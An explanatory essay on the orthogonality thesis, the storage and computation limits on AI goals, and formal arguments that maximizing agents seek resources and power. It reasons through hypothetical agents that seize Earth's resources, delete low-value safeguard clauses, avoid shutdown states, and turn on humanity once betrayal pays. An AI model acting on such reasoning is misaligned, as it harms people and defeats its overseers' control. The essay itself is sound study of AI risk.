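# Do computational limits on goals rule out resource-seeking and maximizing AI?

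## What limits are there on the goals an intelligent agent can have?

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal. "Orthogonal" here means that intelligence and goals can vary separately. A very capable artificial intelligence (AI) might aim at human welfare, at winning chess games, or at something no human would bother with. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the thesis in *The Superintelligent Will*, and it has since become a standard premise in arguments that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Its only role in those arguments is to remove the reassurance that any machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise and therefore kind.

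The orthogonality thesis has exceptions, as its leading defenders concede. Some goals are too big to store or too hard to compute, and a few would destroy the intelligence of any agent that held them. Critics think these limits weaken the case for worrying about AI. Defenders reply that the worrying goals are simple, so these limits don't rule them out.

### Intelligence, goals and utility functions

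Bostrom describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. When he restates the idea, he hedges twice with "more or less". In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) take this as a sign that he meant a guide to what is typically possible, not an infallible principle.

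Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, not wisdom or good values. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. Parfit calls this preference irrational, but the man could still be a superb planner, which is enough to make him intelligent in Bostrom's sense. Reserving the word for agents with sensible aims would not change how much power a machine has if it can plan better than humanity.

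A final goal is one an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is one it pursues because it helps with a final goal. For example, one person might learn carpentry to get a table, and another because the work is pleasant. This example comes from *Orthogonality*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, the online companion to a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Many different final goals give an agent reasons to pursue the same instrumental goals, such as staying in existence or gaining resources. Bostrom calls this pattern instrumental convergence.

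Much of the debate relies on a more exact picture. A utility function U is a rule that scores outcomes. An agent that has one can rate a risky action *a* by its expected utility, which is the average score of the possible outcomes *o*, with each score weighted by its probability:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

A maximizer picks the available action with the highest expected score. Suppose U counts paperclips. One plan yields 10 paperclips for certain, while a riskier plan has a 50% chance of yielding 30 and otherwise yields none. The riskier plan has an expected score of 15, so the maximizer picks it.

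Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that maximizing expected utility is compatible with any ranking of outcomes. For an AI designed to maximize expected utility, the thesis is close to trivial, because a programmer could replace the utility function and leave the planning machinery unchanged. Stuart Armstrong makes this observation in *General Purpose Intelligence* (2013) but does not rest his case on it, because neural networks, evolved programs and human beings do not have a separate component that holds a utility function.

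The field's stock example of an AI goal comes from Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), which imagines a superintelligence, an intellect far better than the best humans in practically every field, whose sole goal is to manufacture as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom wrote that if its makers gave it this goal by mistake, it would turn first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. In *Paperclip maximizer*, Yudkowsky defines the agent's utility as linear in the number of paperclips multiplied by the seconds that each one lasts, so twice as many paperclips always count for twice as much. More resources can always advance this open-ended goal, whereas an agent can fully meet a capped goal such as "make 32 paperclips". Yudkowsky adds that a bounded agent, one with limited memory, time and computing power, can also be a paperclip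 maximizer, so long as it prefers, among the actions it has evaluated, the one that it expects to lead to more paperclips.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent agent could pursue paperclips for their own sake. He asks the reader to suppose that aliens offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. They would build factories, do research, and eat so that they could keep working. They would have to work out how many paperclips each plan would produce and which plan would produce more, and these are questions of fact. A different mind could answer the same questions and act on the answers directly, without being paid.

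Armstrong lists what someone who denies the thesis must believe. They must believe that, for some goal G, no efficient algorithm that could run in the real world has G. They must also believe that a human society would fail to design one even with a strong motive, huge resources and a million years, and that any evolutionary process would fail to produce one. These claims are hard to believe for a goal like making paperclips. But both arguments cover only goals that somebody could pursue if paid to, and the exceptions are among the goals that nobody could pursue even for pay.

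### The exceptions that defenders concede

Bostrom lists some exceptions just before he states the thesis, and he calls them weak constraints. One is memory, since a very unintelligent system may not have room for very complex motivations. A thermostat with a few kilobytes of storage, for example, cannot hold a description of everything a human being cares about. Another is that, for an agent to have a goal, the goal may need a working connection to the processes by which the agent decides, which takes processing power and perhaps intelligence. A robot that stores a list of noble values but never consults it when acting does not have those values as goals.

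*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014), an early critique, argues that memory and processing capacity strongly constrain the goals an agent can have. That may well be right for small systems. But both constraints mainly limit the pairing of low intelligence with elaborate goals, while the argument about catastrophe concerns the part of Bostrom's graph where agents are highly intelligent and presumably have memory to spare.

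The goal of being stupid, by contrast, is a problem for intelligent agents. An intelligent mind can have this goal, but Bostrom remarks that if it can modify itself, it might not stay intelligent for very long.

Armstrong goes further and writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". He excludes all goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, even indirectly, such as wanting to impress people who want the agent to be much less efficient. He adds that it is hard to see how an agent with such a goal could have become intelligent. His strictest example uses Kurt Gödel's proof that any consistent formal system able to express ordinary arithmetic has a true statement, called its Gödel statement, that it cannot prove. Armstrong imagines an agent whose goal is to prove the Gödel statement of the being it would be if it were more intelligent. If the agent became that being, it could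 not prove the statement.

Armstrong also excludes goals so complex that they cripple the agent. An agent cannot function as an intelligent being on any reasonable scale if describing its goal takes five planets' worth of material, or if it needs twenty years each time it checks what its goal is. This leaves his restricted thesis: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are of feasible complexity and do not refer intrinsically to the agent's intelligence. He also drops Bostrom's phrase "freely vary" and tries to show only that these combinations of intelligence and goals can exist, not that an agent could move smoothly from one to another.

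Yudkowsky limits the goals an intelligent agent can have to tractable ones, meaning those for which the agent can find good actions with the computation it has. His example of an intractable goal is to make SHA512, applied to a complete record of the quantum state of the universe, give zero as often as possible. SHA512 is a standard procedure that scrambles any piece of data into a string of 512 bits, and there is no known shortcut for steering the result, so nobody could work out how to achieve this goal. Nobody could make the number of apples on a table both even and odd, either. Yudkowsky also sets aside goals that dictate the agent's own reasons, such as making paperclips for some ultimate reason other than valuing paperclips. *AGI Ruin*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a shorter restriction, that intelligence can in principle serve "any compact goal".

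Armstrong is more permissive than Yudkowsky about contradictory goals. He thinks an agent could have the goal of disproving a basic rule of logic, and would soon recast it as the goal of proving that classical logic is inconsistent, which mathematicians have occasionally attempted. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Armstrong is asking whether an agent can hold the goal, while Yudkowsky is asking whether it can make any progress toward it.

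Restricting the thesis to tractable goals could make it true by definition, since a defender might call any troublesome goal intractable. Yudkowsky prevents this by judging tractability only by how hard it is to find outward actions that serve the goal, such as ways to get more paperclips. If agents turned out to have special difficulty in continuing to pursue every goal except kindness to all sapient life, he would count that against the thesis.

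Some goals can also fail when an agent learns more about the world. In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, Max Tegmark (2014) imagines an AI with the goal of maximizing the number of people whose souls go to heaven. It begins by encouraging compassion and church attendance, then reaches a complete scientific understanding of human beings and finds that there are no souls. Its goal now refers to nothing, which is different from being harder to achieve. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that an agent might have to translate its goal into new concepts when its ontology, its basic inventory of what exists, changes.

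In *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2019) considered several difficulties for the theory, including self-referential goals and Tegmark's challenge. He judged these criticisms far from conclusive, but thought they were reason enough to be cautious about the theory's predictions.

### Possible, simple, likely

The orthogonality thesis has a weak and a strong form. The weak form is that an agent with a given goal exists somewhere in the space of possible designs. The strong form adds that such an agent needs no complication beyond the difficulty of the goal itself. Yudkowsky explains the difference with a paperclip maximizer that works only because a defect keeps it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. If every paperclip maximizer needed such a defect, and the defect held back its intelligence, the weak form could still be true while the strong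 form was false. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this handicap and would outperform the maximizer. Both forms require only that a suitable design exist, so they allow for AI designs that can pursue only functions of their own sensory input.

Jessica Taylor (2024), in *The Obliqueness Thesis*, restates the strong form in terms of code. Write L for description length, the number of bits in the shortest program that specifies something. On her reading, the strong form implies roughly that

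L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal) + a constant

so that a goal which takes 1,000 more bits to specify makes the whole agent about 1,000 bits longer and adds no further surcharge. Taylor rejects this. Goals that reuse parts of an agent's mental machinery are cheaper to add than goals that do not, she argues, so some combinations of mind and goal are more natural than others. (Miller and colleagues use "strong" and "weak" for another contrast: whether a pairing of goal and intelligence is possible in every environment or only in some.)

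Even the strong form of the thesis does not settle which agents people will build. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that a combination of intelligence and goals can be logically possible but not easy to produce in practice, and the If Anyone Builds It page states that the thesis does not cover how hard it is to instil any given goal. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* (2022) accuses defenders of arguing only that unfriendly AI is possible, then writing as though they had shown it to be likely. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible but denies that realistic training, self-modification and competition would plausibly produce one. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) disputes the separation of intelligence from values. It argues that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism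 learns depends on what it needs, and it calls scenarios that assume an absolute separation highly unrealistic.

The objections about likelihood challenge a claim that the argument for catastrophe needs, but the thesis was never meant to establish that claim alone. In Tarsney's reconstruction, the thesis contributes only the point that training an AI to be very capable does not guarantee any particular final goal, whether human welfare or an aversion to power. The argument's claims about likelihood depend on other premises, namely that developers will find it hard to give an AI the goals they intend, or at least to be confident that they have, and that agents with most possible goals tend to seek power.

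Counting the goals that a limit excludes is a poor way to judge whether it makes AI safer. A limit could rule out nearly every conceivable goal and leave all the dangerous ones. It lowers the risk only if it excludes, or makes much less likely, goals whose pursuit would harm humanity on a large scale. Ruling out an agent that wants to be stupid makes nobody safer, because that agent would have become harmless anyway. Ruling out every open-ended goal would lower the risk. The test refers to pursuit because an agent can do damage even if it fails. For example, an agent that tried to disprove a rule of logic would never succeed, but it could use up a great many computers trying.

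## Which goals give an agent reason to take resources without end?

A paperclip maximizer would be dangerous because it would take the land, energy and living things on Earth that people depend on and use them to make paperclips. A powerful agent that wanted all of these for any other purpose would also threaten people. So the goals that matter most for catastrophe are those that give an agent a reason to keep taking resources, and no sufficient reason to stop when it reaches what people need. Open-ended goals are the obvious candidates, but Bostrom argues that many goals that look modest are also of this kind.

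### Why expansion might pay for almost any goal

People gather more than they need to stay alive, but Bostrom observes that they spend much of the surplus on social aims such as status, mates and influence. He nevertheless rejects the inference that a superintelligence with nobody to impress would probably stop early, once it had enough computers to run its own mind and perhaps a pleasant virtual world.

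He first argues that a resource's value depends on what its owner can do with it. With mature technology, an agent could turn matter and energy to almost any use. It could build computers to think faster or for longer, make backup copies of itself, or put up defences. Such projects could easily use more than one planet's worth of material.

Technology would also make resources easier to get. A von Neumann probe is a spacecraft that can repair itself and build copies of itself from whatever it finds. A single successful probe could start a process that gradually colonized much of the observable universe, provided that no intelligent life already occupied it. Because the agent would only have to build the first probe, expansion could be worthwhile even if the extra resources were only slightly valuable to it.

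Bostrom applies this to an agent that cares only about one small region, such as its home planet. The agent doesn't value distant stars for their own sake, but it could use their matter to build stronger defences around the planet and computers that work out better ways to arrange it. Each addition would help less than the one before, but it would also be easier to get, so the agent might never have a reason to stop.

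Impatience might not stop it either. Suppose an agent values everything 1% less for each year it has to wait. If it plans to launch a probe a thousand years from now, both the resources it would gain and those it would use are worth almost nothing to it today, and they are discounted by the same factor. If a launch is worthwhile now, a similar launch will be worthwhile then. The delay between using resources and gaining them does matter. If the gains arrive a thousand years after launch, this agent divides their value by about 23,000, which could be enough to stop it from launching. Bostrom lists a very high discount rate among the reasons a superintelligence might have for not developing a technology.

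Bostrom's most extreme case is an agent whose final goal is "to make 32 paperclips". After making them, it can't be completely certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specification. It can keep testing, and it can gather more resources to run more tests. Each test brings a smaller benefit, but a maximizer prefers a tiny gain to no gain. Bostrom adds the condition that there is "no relevant cost to the agent of doing so".

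### Four goals and one probe

The condition about cost is easier to assess with numbers. A maximizer that is deciding whether to expand follows a simple rule, with both sides measured in units of its own utility:

expand if expected gain > cost

Suppose an agent can launch one probe, which would use up enough metal for 1,000 paperclips. The probe has a one in a thousand chance of working, and if it works, it will yield a trillion paperclips a thousand years from now.

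The first case is an open-ended goal, where utility is the total number of paperclips ever made. The probe has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing a trillion paperclips, so its expected gain is a billion, and launching it means giving up 1,000. The agent launches it. If it succeeds, another probe with the same prospects is worth just as much, because the next trillion paperclips count for as much as the last trillion. The agent therefore has reason to keep taking resources as long as there is matter within reach.

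The 32-paperclip agent has a capped goal. Let its utility be 1 if at least 32 good paperclips exist and 0 if they don't, and suppose that after making and counting them it is 99% sure of success. All the resources in the universe can now add at most 0.01 to its expected utility. Suppose that each further check, with any repairs, removes nine tenths of the remaining doubt. Successive checks then add 0.009, 0.0009, 0.00009 and so on. If checking carries no penalty, the agent never stops. If each check subtracts 0.000001 from its utility, the agent stops after four, because a fifth would add only 0.0000009. It also won't launch a probe that carries the same penalty, however much the probe might bring back, because removing all the remaining doubt would add only 0.000001.

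A tiny penalty for further action is enough to stop the capped agent, but an agent that cares only about whether 32 paperclips exist has no reason to save electricity. Unless expansion itself put the paperclips at risk, its designers would have to build a penalty for effort or resource use into its utility function, or give it other goals that compete for its time. A tiny penalty also deters only actions with tiny gains. Suppose the goal is that the 32 paperclips should last indefinitely, and the agent sees a 5% chance that people will melt them down. Taking control of people to prevent this would add up to 0.05 to its expected utility, which is 50,000 times the penalty for a check. A capped goal is much safer than an open-ended one, but it doesn't make an agent harmless if the agent sees people as a serious threat to its success.

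A time limit can remove the reason to colonize space, but it leaves much of the danger on Earth. If utility is the number of paperclips that exist at the end of this year, the agent has no reason to launch the probe, because it would yield nothing in time. The agent still has a reason to seize every steelworks it can reach before the end of December. Deadlines reduce the danger more when the task is small. *Instrumental Divergence* (Gallow, 2024) describes an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would be irrational for this agent, because it would delay the delivery.

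The last goal includes leaving others alone. Utility is the number of paperclips ever made, minus a quadrillion (a thousand trillion) if the agent takes anything that somebody else is using. The agent will send its probe to an empty star system but not to an inhabited one, where the expected penalty is a trillion and the expected gain only a billion. Such an agent could expand forever without hurting anyone, so endless expansion is not always a catastrophe. But if a successful probe could bring back a million times as much, the expected gain would be a quadrillion and the penalty would no longer deter the agent. To restrain an open-ended goal reliably, the penalty has to grow with the possible gain or work as a flat prohibition. A capped goal is easier to restrain. If complete success is worth 1, a penalty of 2 that is certain to apply outweighs anything the agent could gain.

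One objection turns the orthogonality thesis against Bostrom. If an intelligent agent can have almost any goal, it can have goals that conflict with cosmic expansion, such as keeping nature unspoiled, staying within the solar system or using as few resources as possible. Developers might well choose such goals. A defender can reply that Bostrom claims only that a wide range of goals favour expansion, and that some of these examples are less restrained than they look. An agent that wants as much wilderness as possible to exist may expand to guard it, and may regard humans as the main threat. An agent that cares only about the solar system is the small-region agent again. Goals hold an agent back if they restrict its own conduct, such as by forbidding it to leave the solar system, or if they penalize resource use. Such goals are not hard to describe, so the objection does show that a safe goal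 need not be elaborate.

### What the theorems prove

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the resource argument mathematically. Their model universe is divided into regions. At each step the agent acts in every region, and its available actions in each depend on the resources it assigns there. Some actions use up resources and others produce them. The agent scores the final state of each region, adds up the scores, and always finds the plan with the highest total. If humanity lives in one of the regions and the agent doesn't care what happens there, will it leave that region alone?

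The answer depends on whether the agent has what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a cheap lunch, a plan that returns at least the resources it uses, as solar panels eventually return the energy used to make them. If the human region offers a cheap lunch that needs only resources the agent would otherwise leave idle, at least one of the agent's best plans takes resources from the region, so the agent might do so but won't necessarily. If the extra resources would also let the agent achieve more elsewhere than it could without them, all its best plans take at least some.

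A further theorem covers an agent that cares about the human region a little. Let *u* be the best score that the agent can get from the other regions without outside resources, *v* the score that it can get from them with the help of the human region's resources, and *d* the largest difference that the state of the human region can make to its utility. Every best plan takes resources from the region if

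*v* > *u* + *d*

The inequality explains why the fixed penalty in the probe example fails when the prize is big enough, and why the theorem does not cover every capped goal. If the 32-paperclip agent can make its paperclips without outside help, *v* can't be greater than *u*. The model contains no uncertainty, so the agent has no reason to check its work, and taking more resources is exactly as good a plan as leaving them alone.

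Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate the theorems with a toy universe made of bits. The agent can burn a bit, which ruins it and yields one unit of energy, or spend a unit of energy to flip a bit between 0 and 1. It wants as many 1s as possible in the regions it cares about. In a region it doesn't care about, it burns every bit or all but one, as long as there are enough 0s elsewhere for it to change. In a region it cares about, it turns the bits into 1s or burns them. Inhabitants with their own preferences for the bits are unlikely to get what they want in either region.

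They also use the model to answer the suggestion that a powerful AI would ignore the Earth because space holds far more energy. The agent would leave the Earth alone only if it found that stripping the planet, on top of everything else it was doing, would use more resources than it yielded. They find this implausible, because an average square metre of land receives about 10 million joules of sunlight a day and carries about 100 million joules of chemical energy in living matter. They acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and stands outside the universe it acts on. The model can therefore indicate what a bounded agent would do if it found a way, but not when it would find one.

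Other theorems concern how many different goals favour gaining power. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) used a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves among a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on the state it is in. They defined a state's power as, roughly, the average reward an agent starting there could expect across many possible reward functions. To find out what "most" goals favour, they shuffled a reward function's rewards among the states in every possible way and counted how many of the resulting functions favoured gaining power.

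*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) illustrates the method with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose the player can end up dead, with a cherry or with an apple, and these endings are worth 10, 5 and 0 points in some order. Death is the best ending in two of the six possible orders, and survival is better in the other four. Turner and colleagues proved general results of this kind. If the options that follow one move include a copy of the options that follow another, the move with more options is best for at least as many of the shuffled reward functions as the other. If an agent maximizes its long-run average reward, then under most shuffles it does best to avoid any particular state with no exit, which is how such models often represent shutdown.

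None of this is directly about taking resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They say they do not yet understand when seeking power would disempower anyone else. They also note that designers try to choose good reward functions, so the shuffled versions of a reward function are not all equally likely to occur.

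Turner and Tadepalli removed the assumption that the agent acts optimally. They require only that its decisions be retargetable, meaning that every parameter setting that leads it to choose from a smaller set of outcomes can be rearranged, in one or more ways, into a setting that leads it to choose from a larger set. If there are always three such rearrangements, and they don't overlap, then at least three times as many settings favour the larger set. The result covers both maximizers and a program that picks an ending at random. That program survives Pac-Man two times in three, so it counts as tending to seek power, although it has no goals and would give up nothing to stay alive. Because the result is so general, its conclusion is much weaker than Bostrom's, which concerns agents that would give something up to get resources.

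### Useful to have, rational to pursue

Gallow disputes Bostrom's inference, in his statement of instrumental convergence, from the claim that resources would help an agent achieve its goal to the claim that the agent is likely to pursue them. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many things, but Gallow is not trying to become one, because trying would take too much time and probably fail. One might answer that a superintelligence could get resources with few drawbacks. Gallow responds that a drawback is whatever the agent does not want, and that anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should hesitate to guess what that is. An agent that loves calculating the digits of pi might prefer not to take a break to conquer the world.

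To test the claim formally, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are random. Each complete way the world could be gets a score independent of the others. In a single choice between two acts, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. Given more than two, she is somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. In one example with three acts, her chances of choosing each are 38%, 33% and 29%. Over a series of choices, she also leans towards keeping her present desires and towards acts that leave her more choices later. Gallow finds no such bias towards survival, self-improvement or gathering resources.

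A defender can reply that desires like Sia's hardly resemble goals. Her scores for different worlds are independent, so knowing how much she values a world with a trillion paperclips doesn't help predict how much she values an otherwise identical world with one more. A goal like making paperclips or curing a disease gives similar scores to worlds that are alike in the relevant way, which is why a general-purpose resource is useful for it. Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* limits its definition to goals with short descriptions, calling a strategy convergent if it suits "most compactly describable goals". This reply avoids Gallow's result, but the claim no longer covers nearly all possible goals, and defending it requires evidence that AI systems will have simple goals of the right kind.

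Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, grants that power is useful but asks how far an agent would go to get it. Money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs agents that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. This is a much stronger claim than saying that power is useful or that many agents would seek some of it.

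Thorstad also objects to predicting behaviour by counting shuffled goals. Someone who meets an old lady at a crossing could help, rob, blackmail or murder her. Most ways of shuffling the values of these outcomes make a crime the best one, but it is not mere luck that a decent person helps her across. He also imagines engineers replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorems imply that going in is the best choice under most goals. Either engineers can easily make agents harmless, or the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent will do.

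For an agent with a single open-ended goal, a defender doesn't need to count anything. A paperclip maximizer stays out of Dreamland because there are no paperclips there, and it has no moral objection to robbing banks. It will keep taking resources as long as each further step gains it more paperclips than it loses. But a defender who replies this way concedes that the argument depends on what the agent wants. Thorstad doubts that training would give such extreme goals to systems that understand morality as well as language models do, though this is a dispute about training rather than instrumental reasoning.

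Sharadin (2024), in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, raises the more basic difficulty that arguments like Bostrom's need an account of what it is to promote a goal. He argues that the existing accounts, whether they appeal to probability or to fit, undermine the alarming conclusions. A defender can answer that an act promotes a maximizer's goal if it raises expected utility, but this answer doesn't work for agents without a utility function.

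### When great power is within reach

Tarsney defends part of the convergence claim. He treats an agent as more powerful when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Suppose one option keeps the whole range that another offers and extends it in every direction, as extra money, energy or computing power roughly does. A maximizer with randomly chosen goals will then take the more powerful option with probability 1, and will accept at least a small risk to get it.

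Most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others, so which option an agent prefers depends on its goal. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other three equally likely. The alternative lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to one half and leaves the others at one sixth each. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out and be certain of success instead of having a five in six chance. An agent that only wants one particular outcome prefers the alternative, which gives it a one in two chance of success instead of one in three. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict such choices without more information about the agent's goals.

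This limitation matters less as power gets closer to absolute. A maximizer can't do better than being able to bring about any outcome it likes, so Tarsney expects most maximizers to want near-absolute power, unless they already expect to do very well without it or would have to give up a great deal to get it. The 32-paperclip agent already expects to do very well once it has made and counted its paperclips. He thinks convergence may predict rather little in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful can't hope for near-absolute power and trying to get it is risky.

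Bostrom also limits his conclusion about unlimited acquisition to what he calls a singleton, an agent with no serious rivals. He accepts that expansion may not be worthwhile for agents that can't easily gather and use resources, or for agents competing with others of similar power. An agent that starts late might find that its rivals have already taken everything. If a superintelligence can't be sure that it has no equals, strategic considerations complicate its reasons for acquiring resources in ways that he says nobody fully understands.

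Rivals and the effort of taking resources restrain an agent only while they last. Benson-Tilsen and Soares find that their agent trades and cooperates as long as doing so gets it more than force would. Bostrom gives the example of an agent that calculates digits of pi and behaves well because cooperation gets it more digits. If it came to expect more digits from destroying humanity, it would turn on people at once, without any change in its goal.

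## How much memory and computation does a maximizing goal need?

An agent that would destroy humanity to get more digits of pi is a threat only if a physical machine can store that goal and work out how to pursue it. The length of a goal doesn't determine how hard it is to pursue. Even a one-sentence goal can require too much computation to act on, and an agent might easily pursue a goal that fills a library once it has read it.

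### The size of a goal

A goal's description length, or Kolmogorov complexity, is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. The choice of programming language changes this length by at most a constant, because a program in one language can begin with a translator for another. *Universal Intelligence* (2007), which bases a definition of machine intelligence on this measure, notes that no program can compute it, so people have to approximate it. An upper limit is easier to find, because the shortest program can be no longer than any other program that specifies the goal.

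Counting goals have short descriptions. The AI Alignment Forum page *diamond maximizer* poses the problem of designing an agent that makes as much diamond as it physically can. It defines diamond as carbon atoms bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms, and a carbon atom as a nucleus with six protons. The agent's utility is the total time that carbon atoms spend bonded this way. These definitions fit in about 1,000 characters of plain text, or 8,000 bits.

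Suppose, for illustration, that spelling out the physics raises this to a million bits, and that an agent able to outplan humanity needs a trillion bits for its world model, its stored picture of how things work. A trillion bits is 125 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. If the two lengths simply add, as in Taylor's formula for strong orthogonality, the diamond goal makes the agent longer by one part in a million, and a goal a thousand times as complicated would add 0.1%. Lack of memory rules out Armstrong's planet-sized goals and limits the goals a thermostat can have, but it doesn't prevent an agent clever enough to be dangerous from having a simple open-ended goal.

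These figures describe what the agent stores, which may be far more than the shortest program for it. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) argues that ideal intelligence can be described in a single line. If so, a million-bit goal could be much longer than the shortest program for intelligence. But the one-line design needs unlimited computing power. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) observes that a task such as calculating pi often has both a short, slow program and a long, fast one. A real agent has to store a lot of knowledge and many fast methods, which take up far more memory than a counting goal.

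### Goals that borrow from the mind

Taylor rejects the simple sum because a goal can reuse parts of the mind. In her example, a mind works by building certain algebraic structures and matching them to the world, so values stated in terms of those structures need fewer extra bits. One way to write her correction is

L(agent) ≈ L(intelligence) + L(goal | intelligence) + a constant

where the vertical bar means "given", so that the middle term counts only the bits that the mind does not already contain. For example, describing a paperclip from scratch might take a million bits. A mind that already has concepts for a billion kinds of thing, paperclips among them, needs only a pointer to the right one, and 30 bits are enough to pick one item out of a billion.

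Taylor is right that this makes the simple sum inaccurate. Two goals with equally long definitions can add very different amounts of memory to the same agent. But reusing what the mind already contains can only reduce the memory a goal adds. If the mind contains nothing useful, its designer can still write out the whole definition, so a million-bit goal never needs to add much more than a million bits to any mind. The objection therefore can't show that a short counting goal is too long to store. It also implies that the reduction is largest for goals about things that every capable agent has to model anyway, such as energy and computing power. An agent that wanted as much as possible of either would be dangerous.

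*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* adds that pursuing such a goal can take ongoing computation. A paperclip maximizer has to keep translating between physics and what the essay calls "a leaky, macro-scale monkey-abstraction of bent wire". The essay grants that an agent could do this, and argues only that rivals that don't have to might beat it. But the extra computation seems small, because any agent that builds mines, ships and factories must constantly translate between physics and large everyday objects, whatever it builds them for.

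### What an agent would delete to save space

Bostrom describes a case in which an agent would shorten its own goal. If storing or processing part of its utility function costs a lot, compared with the chance that this part will ever make a difference, the agent has a reason to throw the part away. For a maximizer, the size of the difference matters as well as the chance. Let *c* be the cost of keeping the part, *p* the chance that it will ever change a decision, and *d* how much the agent would lose, by its present standards, if it decided without that part. The agent deletes the part if

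*c* > *p* × *d*

A paperclip maximizer might have a goal that includes a special rule for titanium clips. The rule has a one in a million chance of ever affecting a decision, and if it does, 1,000 paperclips will be at stake. Its expected value is a thousandth of a paperclip, so the agent deletes it if keeping it uses even one paperclip's worth of metal and energy. The agent would never delete the instruction to count paperclips, because that instruction affects nearly every decision.

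An agent could drop safeguards as it could the titanium rule, but only minor ones. Suppose the goal subtracts a quadrillion paperclips if the agent takes something that somebody else is using, and the agent sees a one in a billion chance that this will matter. The safeguard is still worth a million paperclips to the agent. If the penalty were only 1,000 paperclips, the safeguard would be worth a millionth of a paperclip, and the agent would drop it. An agent that underestimated the chance of meeting anybody might also drop a safeguard that it should keep by its own standards.

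So this pressure shortens goals that have many small, rarely used clauses, which may well include human values, but doesn't affect simple counting goals. It is probably weak. In the example with a trillion-bit world model, even a billion-bit goal took up only 0.1% of the agent's memory, and the agent could move rarely used clauses to cheaper, slower storage.

### Stating, judging and finding

A goal with a short description can require an enormous amount of computation. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) shows how easily description length and computation can be confused. It explains a goal's complexity as the length of the shortest description of the goal and of the conditions for achieving it, but its scale of complexity rises with the number of subgoals that an agent has to balance and put in order. Making paperclips is a simple goal by description length, but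 running a worldwide paperclip industry would be near the top of the scale.

A goal can be easy to state and check but hard to achieve. Hutter gives the example of RSA, a widely used encryption method in which users publish the product of two large primes. "Find the two primes" is a short instruction, and anybody can check an answer by multiplying, but finding the primes takes an extremely long time by the method he describes.

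Judging success can also be harder than acting, but an agent can still pursue a goal that it can't always judge if it can find enough cases where success is clear. Suppose an agent's goal is to write as many different programs as possible that never stop running. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell, for every program, whether it will stop. But the agent can write programs that obviously loop forever, and it will never run out of them.

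An agent with Yudkowsky's SHA512 goal could not check whether it had succeeded, and it would have almost no chance of succeeding. Checking would require a record of the whole universe's quantum state, and no machine inside the universe can store a complete record that includes itself. Even with that record, the agent would have to rely on luck to make the hash zero. If SHA512's outputs behave like random strings, each try has a one in 2^512 chance, or about one in 10^154. A computer making 10^30 tries per second for twice the age of the universe would still almost certainly fail. This estimate assumes that SHA512 has no exploitable pattern, which nobody has proved.

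The goal becomes much more worrying if we change it slightly, so that the agent wants to find any message that SHA512 turns into zero. It can then check each try in an instant, and doubling its computers would double its chance of success. That chance would still be tiny, but an agent that cared about nothing else would have a reason to turn the planet into computers. Bitcoin miners already do a milder version of this, using warehouses full of machines to search for inputs that a related function turns into very small numbers.

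Paperclips are different because people can already see how to make more of them. Yudkowsky imagines aliens who pay a superintelligence for each paperclip it makes. He concludes that an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can do at least as well, because both have to do the same calculation.

Taylor basically accepts this, but she notices that the argument substitutes a strange belief for a strange goal. Changing an agent's beliefs can generally have the same effect on its choices as changing its goals. Suppose an agent thinks two worlds are equally likely, and must choose between a bet worth 10 to it in the first world and a bet worth 6 in the second. The expected scores are 5 and 3, so it takes the first bet. Another agent thinks the first world is twice as likely as the second, but values the first prize at only 5. Its expected scores are about 3.3 and 2, which are in the same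 proportion, so it chooses the same bet.

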